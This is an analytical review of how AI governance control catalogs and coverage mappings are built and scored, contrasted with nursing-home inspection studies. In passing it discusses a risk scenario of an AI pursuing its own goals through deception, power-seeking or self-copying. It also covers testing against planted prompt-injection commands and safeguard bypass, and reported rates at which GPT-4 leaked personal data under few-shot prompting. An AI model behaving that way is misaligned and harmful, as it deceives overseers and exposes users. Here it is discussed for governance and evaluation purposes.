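| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

The published figures correspond to 54, 24 and 21 serious concerns. The discrepancy may arise because the paper defines "high" in two ways. Its formula includes concerns that are likely and of moderate severity, but the risk matrix in its appendix rates those as moderate risk. If four or five concerns in each document fell into that cell, the published percentages would be correct under the formula. This wouldn't explain why the paper's discussion section gives NIST a CSGP of 56.41%. On the recalculated figures, the three frameworks are practically tied.

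The July 2025 revision of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* keeps the same table and the conflict over ALTAI's total. In the revised abstract, Madhavan and colleagues again give 69.23% as the share of identified risks that NIST "fails to address".

The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of a document's total risk score that comes from one root cause. These shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of root causes, whatever the document contains. The average is 0.25 for NIST and the UK toolkit, which have four root causes each, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three. ALTAI's average is higher only because it lacks the fourth category, but the paper treats it as a sign of weakness.

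The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk score, then adds up the products. It is highest when one root cause dominates. ALTAI scored 0.51 because 19 of its 28 concerns came from under-defined processes. The paper interprets this score as the greatest exposure to attack.

The paper also illustrates the concerns with real incidents, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting offensive messages in 2016, and the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. These incidents show that the kinds of harm are real, but neither can show that the documents' wording caused any, because Tay came before all three frameworks and the Uber crash came before NIST's.

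The individual findings are more useful than the scores. Anyone revising the NIST framework could go through them and decide, for example, whether "acceptable limits" needs a definition. The totals are weak evidence of which framework is better, because a longer document has more text in which to find problems. Madhavan and colleagues attribute ALTAI's low count to its narrower scope. A rate per control would also be hard to interpret, because their score tables label the NIST document as the Playbook, a companion with far more text than the framework's 72 subcategories.

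They recommend more prescriptive controls. Their findings support this for undefined terms, but the requirements on CGI scripts and expiring passwords show that such controls can become outdated.

### A constructed example: testing a general-purpose model

A single control can be read the same way. This example is hypothetical, and an actual auditor might decide differently. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model, sells access to banks, schools and programmers, and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Like the lender, it needs a documented test plan with criteria to satisfy control A.6.2.4.

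The least evidence that could plausibly pass contains everything the control literally requires and might fit on two pages. The company names one public question-answering benchmark, states that staff will run it before each release, and requires each new model to score at least as well as the previous one. It attaches the latest score and a manager's signature.

But the benchmark has little to do with what customers use the model for. The file contains nothing about whether the model invents legal citations, helps people write malware, follows instructions hidden in a web page, or deletes the wrong files when a customer lets it use a computer. The lender's thin test plan at least measured its model's only task, while this benchmark covers a tiny part of what the model can do.

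Strong evidence would link each serious risk in the company's risk assessment to a test. For hidden instructions, it might include several hundred tasks in which the model reads documents with planted commands, and a maximum failure rate that the company chose and justified before seeing the results. The company would test the version that customers get, with the same tools and safeguards. Outside testers would have enough time and access to seriously try to break those safeguards. The auditor would receive complete transcripts and could check the scoring of a random sample.

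Two other documents would be especially convincing, because a company that only wants the certificate has little reason to produce them. One is a record of a time when the model failed a criterion and the company delayed or changed the release. The other is a list of what the company didn't test.

Both files match the wording of A.6.2.4. A strict auditor could still reject the thin one under the standard's other provisions, so the pass rule matters as much here as it did in the six-element model. Researchers using the method of Stevens and colleagues would probably log the control as an under-defined process. Two of their usual remedies, naming a responsible person and setting a deadline, would add a name and a date to the thin file but leave the benchmark unchanged.

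If a narrower control required tests of whether users can bypass the model's safeguards, the thin file would fail, but the company could still pass by running ten old prompts from the internet. Listing 500 prompts in the standard would prevent that only until developers trained their models to refuse those 500. The control would then be as outdated as the one on CGI scripts. It might be better for a control to specify how the company must test, including who does the testing, how much access they have and when the company sets its thresholds. Such requirements would probably become outdated more slowly than a list of attacks.

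*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a license for each deployment, because ISO certification doesn't establish whether a particular system should run in a particular place. Regulators would refuse the license if any of five scores, including risk and human control, fell below a threshold. This strict rule would block a system with a thin compliance file only if the tests behind the scores were good.

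### Whether anyone should read standards this way

Standards bodies reasonably object that they never wrote these documents as checklists. NIST made this point about compliance programs to Stevens and colleagues. MITRE, the nonprofit that helps run the main public list of software vulnerabilities, declined to treat the team's findings as vulnerabilities and replied that the IRS publication was never detailed enough to guide secure coding.

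The objection is in some ways stronger for AI, because systems differ so much that a general framework has to leave organizations to adapt it. Madhavan and colleagues concede that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were meant to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI, with security as a secondary concern. They complain that organizations rely on these frameworks for security anyway, but say they don't accuse the frameworks of failing at their intended purposes.

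Reading a standard one line at a time can also exaggerate its gaps. Stevens and colleagues dropped 11 possible concerns about the IRS publication after finding the missing details in later sections. The NERC expert pointed out that other standards in the same family made up for some of the gaps in CIP 007-6, which the team had read in isolation. Similarly, anyone who judges ISO/IEC 42001 by A.6.2.4 alone will underestimate what a good auditor could demand.

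The objection is about what authors intended, but auditors don't necessarily follow those intentions. All four experts in Stevens and colleagues' study had first-hand experience of auditors using security standards as line-by-line checklists. In early 2018, three auditors checked New York City's systems against the IRS publication line by line, in places down to the access settings on firewalls. City staff had spent about four months preparing. The PCI DSS and NERC experts had used those standards as checklists when they audited other organizations.

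This testimony comes from four people and concerns security standards, so it doesn't establish what AI auditors do. Stevens and colleagues consider checklist use almost inevitable when failure brings large penalties and exceeding the minimum earns nothing. NERC, for example, can impose fines of up to $1 million a day. AI standards usually lack such penalties. Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Choose the Right AI Standard* notes that ignoring ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework typically brings no direct regulatory penalty, although a company may lose business if customers expect compliance. So the pressure to pass is weaker, but a company that needs a certificate to win a contract still has a reason to get it as cheaply as possible.

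Stevens and colleagues advise standards writers to assume that someone will use their standard as a checklist. They want controls that apply broadly across a field and are concrete enough for literal compliance to provide real security, though they admit this may sometimes be impossible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly calls for AI security standards with measurable specifications that work in many different settings. A.6.2.4 works in many settings, but it does so by leaving the measurements to the organization.

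For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Three said that ISO standards were no longer sufficient and that AI systems needed real-time technical assessment. Two wanted certifications that could be validated quantitatively, and eight mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI.

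The audits they described mainly concerned ISO 27001, the equivalent management-system standard for information security. Participants said these audits focused more on keeping documentation than on its quality, and people had to judge for themselves how much was enough. Some employees' bonuses depended on certification. An organization under those conditions could easily produce something like the two-page test file.

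The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own professional networks. It included security and data specialists but no machine learning engineers. The counts include only interviewees who raised a point, so a count of three does not mean that the other twelve disagreed. The interviews are better evidence of how weak audits can happen than of how common they are.

Almost half of the participants saw compliance as a spectrum, with metrics and levels that depend on how an organization uses its AI. A certificate that reported these levels could let customers distinguish the company with two pages of evidence from the one with transcripts and outside testers, whereas a simple pass would look the same for both.

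## Studies that count how many risks a catalog covers

Reading a catalog line by line finds faults in its controls but is worse at finding risks that no control mentions. Researchers usually look for those risks with a mapping. They choose a list of risks, decide which ones each control addresses, and record each match as a link. For example, a control on who can log in to an AI system would be linked to theft of the model but probably not to biased output. The catalog's coverage is the share of risks with at least one link.

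The counting is easy, but the result depends on how generously the researchers hand out links as well as on the list they choose.

### Credo AI's Unified Control Framework

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, describe how they built such a mapping. They work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and wanted one short set of controls that a business could use both to manage risks and to comply with several laws.

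The researchers first compiled 50 risk scenarios of 15 types, drawing on NIST's framework, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of existing lists of AI risks. Some scenarios are harms to the public, such as toxic content or mass surveillance. Nine are legal, operational or supplier problems, including vendor lock-in and trouble connecting AI to older software.

Next they wrote at least one control for each scenario, over 100 in total. Many overlapped because documentation, testing and monitoring help with lots of risks, so they merged the overlapping ones until 41 remained. Each of the 41 links to between 1 and 8 scenarios, with an average of 4.1. That makes about 170 links, or between three and four controls for the average scenario.

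The controls therefore cover the whole list, which was almost inevitable because the team wrote them from it. The average of 4.1 links per control is also not very informative, since a high average mostly indicates that the controls are broad. For example, if one control addresses two scenarios and another addresses two different ones, merging them doubles the average to four, but the organization's work stays the same.

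Eisenberg and colleagues ran a better test by comparing their catalog with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which they hadn't used to build it. They listed the law's requirements, and the catalog's 41 controls matched all but one. (The paper counts 14 requirements in its results and 12 in its methods and appendix.) The exception was the duty of organizations that use a high-risk system to disclose any algorithmic discrimination they discover. The catalog had one control for incidents of harmful content and another for privacy incidents, but neither covered a discovery of discrimination. The team added a 42nd control, for a general-purpose incident response mechanism.

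This is a small piece of evidence for broad controls, because a general control closed a gap that two narrow ones left. It also shows a weakness in coverage counts. The risk list already included unequal performance across demographic groups, and the catalog had controls for fairness testing and monitoring, so that risk presumably counted as covered. But the catalog lacked one particular response to it, and counting the risks linked to at least one control would not reveal that.

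The trial was fairly narrow because, according to the paper's table, the Colorado requirements involve only 10 of the 42 controls. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the other 32. Dhiman also notes that Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

### An AI that pursues its own goals

One of the 50 scenarios is an AI system that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The description includes systems that use manipulation or deception to seek power or spread copies of themselves. These behaviors together count as one scenario, as does vendor lock-in.

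Eisenberg and colleagues publish only part of their mapping, but Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, cite the link from this scenario to CONTROL-037, "Implement AI alignment validation system". The control calls for processes to check that a system stays aligned with human values, and mentions tests for goal preservation, monitoring for "objective drift", attention to deceptive behavior, and interpretability techniques (methods for examining what happens inside a model).

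This is a reasonable description of what people want, but it is very hard to audit as a control for a business. Most businesses rent their models from a developer and can't look inside them, so they couldn't use many interpretability techniques even if those techniques reliably detected bad goals. A business could still write a document describing a validation process, ask the model some questions about ethics every quarter, and file the answers. Whether that would pass depends on the auditor, as it did with the lender's test plan. In the mapping, the link would look the same as one backed by months of research. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that controls like this need more work.

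CONTROL-021, "Establish frontier AI safety framework", fits even more into one line. It calls for policies on when a developer may scale up a system, including risk assessments, capability thresholds and limits on deployment. Setting a capability threshold alone means deciding which abilities would be dangerous, finding a way to measure them, and committing in advance to what the company will do if a model has them. The entry cites *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an entire paper on how to tell good versions of this control from bad ones. Yet CONTROL-021 counts as one of 42 controls, just like the one on tracking a system's carbon footprint, and it is among those with the most links.

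Eisenberg and colleagues deliberately kept the catalog short so that it would fit into a business's existing processes, and they admit that some controls summarize whole areas of expertise. Each control comes with guidance on actions and evidence, but somebody still has to turn it into specific tasks for each use before an auditor can check it properly.

They acknowledge other limits too. The framework doesn't measure how much risk any control removes. Linking a control to a risk means only that the reduction is assumed to be "non-negligible", and the amount depends on the circumstances. They validated the risks and controls mainly by interviewing colleagues, six at first and seven later, and didn't systematically survey practitioners in other businesses. AI models helped to group the risks, look for gaps in the mapping and draft the guidance, and staff reviewed the results. These limits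 don't mean the controls are bad, but the judgment that the mapping is complete is largely the opinion of one company's staff.

### Mappings between catalogs

The same method can measure how well one catalog covers another catalog instead of a list of risks. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* rates how well the US government's security catalog addresses 37 clauses attributed to ISO/IEC 42001. The average rating is 53%, which the project describes as an informed estimate.

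The same ratings support several other figures. Every clause has at least a weak match, so counting any link would give 100%. Only 11 clauses reach the level the project calls substantial (65% or more), so counting only those would give 30%. No clause reaches the level it calls full, so counting only full matches would give 0%.

Some of the weakest links between controls and clauses are based on shared vocabulary. Open Security Architecture links SP 800-53's labeling controls to a clause on labeling training data, but those controls are about marking documents as confidential. The project points this out and calls it a major gap. A study that recorded only whether a link exists would count the clause as covered.

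A bigger problem with the 53% is that many of the clauses aren't the ones in the published standard. The project describes A.7.4 as covering data labeling and annotation, but the actual clause is about data quality. It describes A.4.5 as covering continuity and resilience, but the actual control is about documenting the organization's system and computing resources. So the figure mostly measures how SP 800-53 compares with someone's idea of what an AI standard should contain.

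Other papers contain the same kind of error. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) merges 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework into 12 controls for AI in transport. Six of the 12 cite groups A.12 to A.18 of ISO/IEC 42001's Annex A, which ends at A.10. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) links poisoned training data to "Control 6.3.1" and declining accuracy to "Control 6.4.1", neither of which exists. ISO and IEC charge for the standard, which may lead people to work from secondhand summaries.

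Butt and colleagues wrote software to check their mapping, and it found no broken links. The software only tests whether the entries in its own database connect to each other. They state that this check can't establish whether the links are correct, and they plan to have two independent practitioners classify a sample of 30 obligations.

Their coverage figures need similar care. For a deployment with AI in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud, the 12 controls cover an average of 91.7% of the obligations in the three documents. For NIST alone, the figure is 88.7%, or 55 of 62 subcategories. The team excluded ten of NIST's 72 subcategories as preliminary to any control, and counting those as uncovered would lower the share to 76%. Coverage also barely depends on the deployment. An invented rural intersection with just a pedestrian detector and a signal controller scores 88.1%, because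 the figure mainly reflects how the catalog's entries connect on paper.

*UGAF-ITS* includes a direct test of granularity, which is rare in this literature. Butt and colleagues regrouped the same 154 obligations into 8 broad controls and then into 36 narrower ones, and recalculated several structural measures. The share of controls that draw on all three source documents was 100% with 8 controls, 100% with 12, and zero with 36. The zero was inevitable because the team created the 36 controls without merging obligations from different documents, so it is not evidence against fine-grained catalogs.

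Butt and colleagues concede that their 12 controls do not score better than the coarser set of 8 on any structural measure. They prefer 12 because a shorter list would combine activities that happen at different times and have different people in charge, such as designing human oversight and interrupting a system. This reason is sensible, but it comes from considering how the work is done rather than from the mapping.

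The overlap between two catalogs also depends on which one is used as the base. Bregkou's 145 full matches between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix are 59% of the matrix's 247 entries. The share of the standard's 38 controls that the matrix addresses could easily be much higher, because each control has 247 entries it could match. A statement that the two catalogs "overlap by 59%" is therefore incomplete unless it says which catalog the percentage refers to.

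Despite these problems, such tables are useful to an organization that already has one certificate and wants to know what to do next. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) presents the first version of the mapping as a way to find gaps quickly and add AI controls to an existing security program. It also points to ISO's information security standards where their controls might close a partial gap. If an organization uses a link only to decide where to look, a mistake in it wastes about an hour. The same mistake is more serious if an auditor accepts the link as evidence that a control is in place.

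### Which risks governance documents mention

*The AI risk repository* (2024), from a team at MIT, counts coverage on a larger scale and reports that the average source document examines 67% of the repository's seven risk domains. These domains are broad. One combines AI safety, failures and limitations, so a document could count as covering it by discussing unreliable software, without ever mentioning a system with harmful goals.

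Saeri and colleagues, from the same project, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, including Credo AI's, and sorted them by type. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 and risk management for 125, while only 9 concerned model alignment, which the researchers define as technical methods to make AI systems follow human values and intentions.

The 1% figure for alignment depends partly on how finely each document divides its mitigations, so it doesn't measure how much effort frameworks devote to alignment. NIST's Generative AI Profile and a UK government document, both finely divided, supplied 203 and 170 of the mitigations, together 45% of the total. A framework that covered alignment in one broad entry would add only one mitigation to the count, however demanding that entry was. Counting documents instead avoids some of this distortion, and 5 of the 13 have at least one mitigation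 on alignment. Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect importance, and they didn't evaluate whether any of the mitigations work.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, go further by distinguishing a mention of a risk from substantial treatment. They examine 684 US federal documents, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency guidance. An AI model rated each document's coverage of each of 24 risks as none, minimal (a few sentences at most, with no specific measures) or good (clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph). The team first compared several models with human reviewers in a trial on six documents.

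Security vulnerabilities in AI systems are mentioned in 332 documents and covered well in 73. The risk of an AI pursuing its own goals is mentioned in 38 and covered well in 10. Risks from several AI systems interacting are mentioned in nine and covered well in one. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well.

From these counts, one can calculate how much of the risk list federal documents cover under different rules:

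| Rule for calling a risk covered | Risks covered, out of 24 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least one document mentions it | 23 | 96% |
| At least one document has good coverage of it | 22 | 92% |
| At least 10% of documents mention it | 14 | 58% |
| At least 10% of documents have good coverage of it | 4 | 17% |

Each of these rules is plausible. The second row is the most relevant if one good law is enough to deal with a risk, but the fourth might be if the risk needs attention from many agencies. Hung and colleagues treat all their counts as measures of attention rather than of adequate regulation, partly because they left out general laws that also apply to AI.

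They also compare the counts with an independent estimate of need, from a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each economic sector is to each risk. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but only 20% of the documents that cover this risk mention finance. This may not be a real gap, because banks already face plenty of other regulation. But unlike an overall coverage percentage, the comparison gives a regulator a specific place to check.

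### How one catalog can score 90% or 45%

Even with a fixed rule for linking controls to risks, the way a researcher divides the risk list can change the result. Suppose a catalog's controls link to nine of ten risk categories, missing only loss of control over AI agents, so coverage is 90%. A second researcher finds the missed category too broad and splits it into 11 risks, such as deceiving operators, disabling monitoring and making unauthorized copies. The list now has 20 risks and the controls still link to nine, so coverage falls to 45% even though neither the catalog nor the AI systems have changed.

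If the researcher splits the missing category into k risks, coverage is 9 / (9 + k). A defender of the catalog could merge the missing category with a neighboring one and report coverage of 9 / 9, or 100%.

A category can also count as covered when the controls miss some of its risks. Suppose the researcher leaves the missing category whole and splits one of the nine others into 11 risks. If the controls address all 11, coverage rises to 19 of 20, or 95%. If they address only one, coverage drops to 9 of 20, or 45% again.

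A catalog with broad categories can easily score high on coverage. Huwyler sorted 133 reported AI incidents into nine threat domains, with none left over, and called this 100% coverage. Of these, 81 went into "misuse", which includes jailbreaks, deepfakes, disinformation and staff using unapproved AI tools. Domains this broad would probably fit most new incidents too, so the result is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

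Weighting the risks would make the coverage score much less arbitrary. Each risk's weight would be its share of the total expected harm, and the score would be the sum of the weights of the risks that the controls address. If the missing category accounts for half of the harm, weighted coverage is 50% whether the list has one entry for it or 11, because splitting a category also splits its weight. The calculation could also include how well the controls work. If they removed a tenth of the harm in each category they addressed, the catalog would reduce total harm by 5%, despite its original score of 90%.

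Nobody knows these numbers very precisely. The MIT survey asked experts about the severity and probability of risks, which could help set the weights, but estimates of what each control achieves are mostly missing. A rough weighted figure with a wide range might still be better than an exact count of the risks covered, at least if the weights were published so that others could dispute them.

Another option is to standardize how broad each risk category is. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) do this with a practical rule from the auditing firm Eticas. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different test methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. Each of the resulting 70 risks stands for roughly one kind of test, so a count of the uncovered ones indicates roughly how many kinds of test are missing, although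 the risks may still differ in importance.

### What a link establishes

A link records a judgment that a control is relevant to a risk. These judgments can be valuable, particularly for finding risks with no links, which are good candidates for new controls, as with the missing disclosure duty in Colorado. A link is much weaker evidence that a risk is well controlled, because a relevant control may provide almost any level of protection.

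Galdon Clavell and colleagues make their links more informative by grading each one as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. They grade the link between unequal outcomes for protected groups and ISO/IEC 42001's control on impact assessment as close rather than exact, because the first is a harm and the second is an activity. An organization can assess the impact of a biased system and still deploy it.

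Dhiman raises a related objection about links between standards and laws. Because ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system and not a product, a bank's data policy might satisfy the standard while the training data for its credit model fails the EU AI Act's requirements. A table that links the standard's data provision to the Act's can therefore mislead the bank about its legal position, even if both provisions cover the same subject.

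The Eticas paper also shows how little links to frameworks reveal about a model's behavior. It connects leaks of personal information to entries in seven external frameworks, and those links would be the same however often a model leaked. It then uses published test results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. When testers put email addresses in the model's context and asked for them, it disclosed them in 0% of trials. The rate was 51% with one example of such a disclosure in the prompt and 84% with three.

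The Eticas system shows an empty slot for each way a risk can occur that has no test yet. For personal information, the empty slot is leakage between customers of the same service. A control mapping could similarly include a space beside each link between a control and a risk, for evidence of how much the control reduces that risk. Credo AI's published framework has no such evidence for any of its links.

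## Field studies of inspectors and auditors with short and long lists

The most detailed observations of people working through lists of requirements come from outside AI. Since the 1980s, researchers have followed nursing-home inspectors on their visits and compared the findings of separate teams at the same home. AI audits are too new for similar studies, but a nursing-home inspector is in much the same position as an AI auditor with a control catalog, because both must reach a verdict on every item in a limited time.

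### Nursing homes: 31 standards in Australia, over 500 in the United States

In 1987, after several scandals, the Australian government gave its nursing-home inspectors a list of 31 broad standards. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a "homelike environment". Governments, nursing homes, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the wording, and critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, admit that at first they agreed with the critics and thought inspectors couldn't rate such standards consistently.

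In the United States, the list of standards kept getting longer. When inspectors treated two similar homes differently, the industry blamed vague standards and lobbied for tighter ones. Consumer groups also wanted tighter standards because they thought vague ones were unenforceable, and legislators, scientists and lawyers agreed. So each broad standard was split into two narrower ones, and later each of those was split into three. Diver predicted that people who disagree will settle on vague wording, which fits Australia but not the United States. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards. A reform cut them to 357, but a 1987 law added many more, and states had their own lists. Most US inspectors ended up checking over a thousand regulations.

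To measure agreement in Australia, the researchers sent a senior nurse to each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. They didn't discuss the standards during the visit, and each side then rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.96 after the two sides compared notes. Even on the homelike environment, they independently gave 88% of the homes the same rating.

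Three American studies had found much less agreement:

- In Wisconsin, a federal team visited 20 homes about a month after state inspectors. The visits produced 437 deficiencies, and the two teams agreed on only 8% of them. According to a federal memorandum, most of the problems that the second team found had already existed at the first visit.
- In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes a day after the first. It cited only 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited, although it found twice as many deficiencies overall.
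- In New York and Massachusetts, two teams inspected 13 homes at the same time, which is a better design. Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies.

### What inspectors did with the long list

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also draw on observations of 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States between 1988 and 1993. The American inspectors repeatedly used a small part of the list. One said of the state regulations, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly", and added that most never got used.

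In a good American inspection, the inspectors generally gathered information, met to share the problems they had found, and agreed on which ones mattered before looking for a numbered regulation to cite for each. The team leader then marked all the remaining standards as met, without reading them or checking that a colleague had collected any evidence. In a bad inspection, the inspectors divided up the list and each wrote up a share with little input from the others.

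A standard marked "met" could therefore mean that the home complied or that nobody had checked. One Chicago team marked every dietary standard as met because the dietary problems looked too serious to examine in the time available. When a dietitian inspected them properly two weeks later, many of those ratings changed to "not met".

Unlike the auditor in the 80-hour model, who divided the time equally among the controls, real inspectors made choices that depended heavily on habit and training. A nursing-home administrator told the researchers that a team with a pharmacist would find pharmacy deficiencies and a team with a nurse would find nursing ones. The order of the questions mattered too. Inspectors who had to interview residents from a long form started at the top and fudged or ignored the later questions because they ran out of time or the resident got tired.

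The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had wanted them to have less. An inspector could cite a problem either under a regulation the home had broken before, making it a repeat violation, or under a minor one with no real consequences.

Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They listed the positive and negative evidence for each and went back for more if they didn't have enough. They then explained every rating to the home's managers, whereas American teams explained only the failures. This difference may matter as much as the length of the list, although explaining 500 ratings would hardly be practical. Even with 31 standards, Australian reports often ran to more than 50 pages until 1990, because teams had to justify each rating in writing. The government then let them group the standards under seven objectives, which cut the reports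 to about ten pages.

### Whether the agreement figures are comparable

Comparing 0.93 with 8% exaggerates the difference between the countries, because the Australian figure covers the ratings of every standard, while the American figure covers only the problems that at least one team cited.

If two inspectors check the same 500 items and each cites 20, with 4 in common, a researcher could truthfully report their agreement as either 11% or 93.6%. The first figure is the 4 shared citations divided by the 36 different items they cited between them. The second also counts the 464 items both inspectors passed, so they agree on 468 of the 500.

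The 93.6% is misleading as well, because two inspectors who pass nearly everything will mostly agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, each inspector cites 4% of the items, so chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96², or 92.3%. Kappa is then about 0.17, which is poor. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* reports the same effect in real data. Nurses from the homes and from the research team agreed 89.1% of the time on an indicator for urinary tract infections, but kappa was only 0.45 because few residents had such an infection.

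The Australian results remain fairly strong on this measure. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, report kappas of 0.77 to 0.89 for the homelike environment and 0.83 to 0.87 for the proper use of restraints. Fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes, so the agreement was not just a result of every home passing.

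The 0.93 for total scores is less informative because two raters can give a home the same total while failing it on different standards. The book describes the figure as a kappa, but the 1995 paper describes it as a reliability coefficient, which is more plausible because kappa is normally used for categories.

Rough kappas can be calculated for the American studies too, assuming that each home faced 500 standards and that most of them passed.

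| Study | Time between visits | Share of all cited problems that both teams cited | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | About a month | 8% | About 0.13 (estimate) |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day | About 9% | About 0.15 (estimate) |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | None | 58% | About 0.7 (estimate) |
| Australia, 50 homes, homelike environment | None | Not reported | 0.77 to 0.89 |

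Tennessee's 25% was a share of the first team's citations only. It becomes 9% here as a share of all the problems that either team cited. For example, if the first team made 100 citations and the second made 200, with 25 in common, they cited 275 different problems, and 25 is about 9% of 275.

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where both sets of raters were in the home together. The gap there is small, and 13 homes are too few to show that it's real. The American studies also differ more from one another than the best of them differs from Australia. List length can't explain the differences among the American studies, because all three used long lists.

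Braithwaite and Braithwaite also acknowledge that a longer list gives inspectors more ways to classify the same fault. If two teams both notice untreated bedsores but cite different regulations, the study counts this as disagreement. They reply that the home has still been treated inconsistently. That is a good answer for the home's owner, but both teams did check the same risk.

The two systems differed in more than length. Braithwaite and Braithwaite credit five features of the Australian system, including its reliance on what residents said and the freedom it gave inspectors to follow leads. Also, 93% of Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. The study covered only two states, and the researchers suspected that inspectors in different states would agree less. In the fuller report on the Australian data, *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services*,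 Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues (1991) found strong support for the reliability of the standards in general but raised doubts about some of them.

Two smaller studies were each done within a single country. Researchers in Wisconsin had teams of nursing-home professionals rate nine homes on just 11 criteria, and reliability averaged 0.78. In Britain, a checklist for residential care homes had a reliability of 0.38 over a four-week gap, which rose to 0.67 when researchers kept only the most reliable items. But dropping the items that people disagree about is bound to raise agreement, whether or not those items matter.

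The observations of inspectors at work are stronger evidence than the agreement figures because they show directly that people with very long lists pass items they haven't examined. It is unclear how much this reduces agreement.

### Consistent ratings and poor care

Inspectors can agree with each other and still miss serious problems. One Australian standard covered helping residents keep control of their money. Inspectors asked a manager to explain the home's system, looked at some documents, and asked residents and visitors whether they had any problems. Different inspectors who did this gave the same rating. But a full audit of the accounts might have revealed that the home was defrauding its residents, and a team that did one would have disagreed with the others.

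Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that the first Australian visit may reliably find only the problems that "shallow digging" can reveal. American inspectors had to watch staff hand out medication and count the mistakes, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. They also watched nurses treat bedsores. Australian visits consistently missed such problems. The narrow, prescriptive requirement to watch a medication round was useful because the inspector observed the care itself, much as a behavioral test measures what an AI model does.

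Narrow requirements worked much less well when inspectors relied on paperwork. *Regulating Aged Care* describes an American study of residents at risk of bedsores, who need staff to change their position regularly. According to the records, staff did this every two hours for 95% of them, but observers found that 78% went more than three hours without being moved. In another study, of 779 residents, those whose records listed scheduled help with using the toilet reported getting no more help than the others.

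Australia's later history shows that a short list can fail too. In the late 1990s, the government replaced its inspections with an accreditation system that had 44 expected outcomes. The share of homes with no failures rose from 67% in the first round to 89% in the latest round the book covers. Braithwaite and colleagues doubt that care had improved that much, because officials were under pressure to report better compliance every year. At one home, three assessors privately agreed that the poor standard of care worried them, then gave the managers no negative findings. Inspectors' ratings will also almost inevitably agree when nearly every home passes.

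Concern about neglect and abuse eventually led to a national inquiry, the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, whose *Final Report* (2021) called for fundamental reform and made 148 recommendations. The commission estimated that at least one in three people in residential or home care had experienced substandard care. It also considered the extent of substandard care very difficult to measure precisely (reproduced in the blog North Coast Voices, 2021). The estimate is a good reason not to treat consistent inspections as evidence of adequate care, though it doesn't refute the agreement study's 0.93, because it came almost three decades later and also covers home care.

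Some of the commission's criticisms were about wording. The *Final Report Volume 3A* (2021) notes that the standards then in force set minimum requirements and didn't define high-quality care. It also cites an expert witness who pointed out that the rules on restraining residents required an "assessment" without saying what that involved, and who wondered whether a phone call would be enough. The commission proposed much more specific rules that would require an accredited independent expert to be involved, staff to try alternatives first, and the home to lodge a plan with the regulator.

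Australia has since revised its standards but kept the list short. Eight standards became mandatory in 2019, and seven replaced them when a new Aged Care Act took effect in November 2025. The Australian Department of Health's *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards* (2025) divides each standard into numbered outcomes, such as one on the dining experience. Ageing Australia (2025), an association of care providers, calculated that 13% of the expectations were new and complained about the overall burden of the new rules. The number of standards has fallen from 31 to seven, but the regulator's guide for providers, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Strengthened Quality Standards*, runs to 247 pages.

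### Financial audits before and after 2007

Evidence from other fields is thinner. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the UK government, Decker (2018) examined research on choosing between prescriptive rules and broad goals, and found little systematic empirical work. Most real systems were hybrids, such as goals with optional guidance or rules with exceptions. Too many rules had sometimes caused high costs, confusion and inconsistent enforcement. Under broad goals, smaller firms tended to do too much or too little, and consultants sold them advice on how much was enough. Decker also cites US nursing homes as an example of rules working badly, so that part of the review may not be independent of the studies above.

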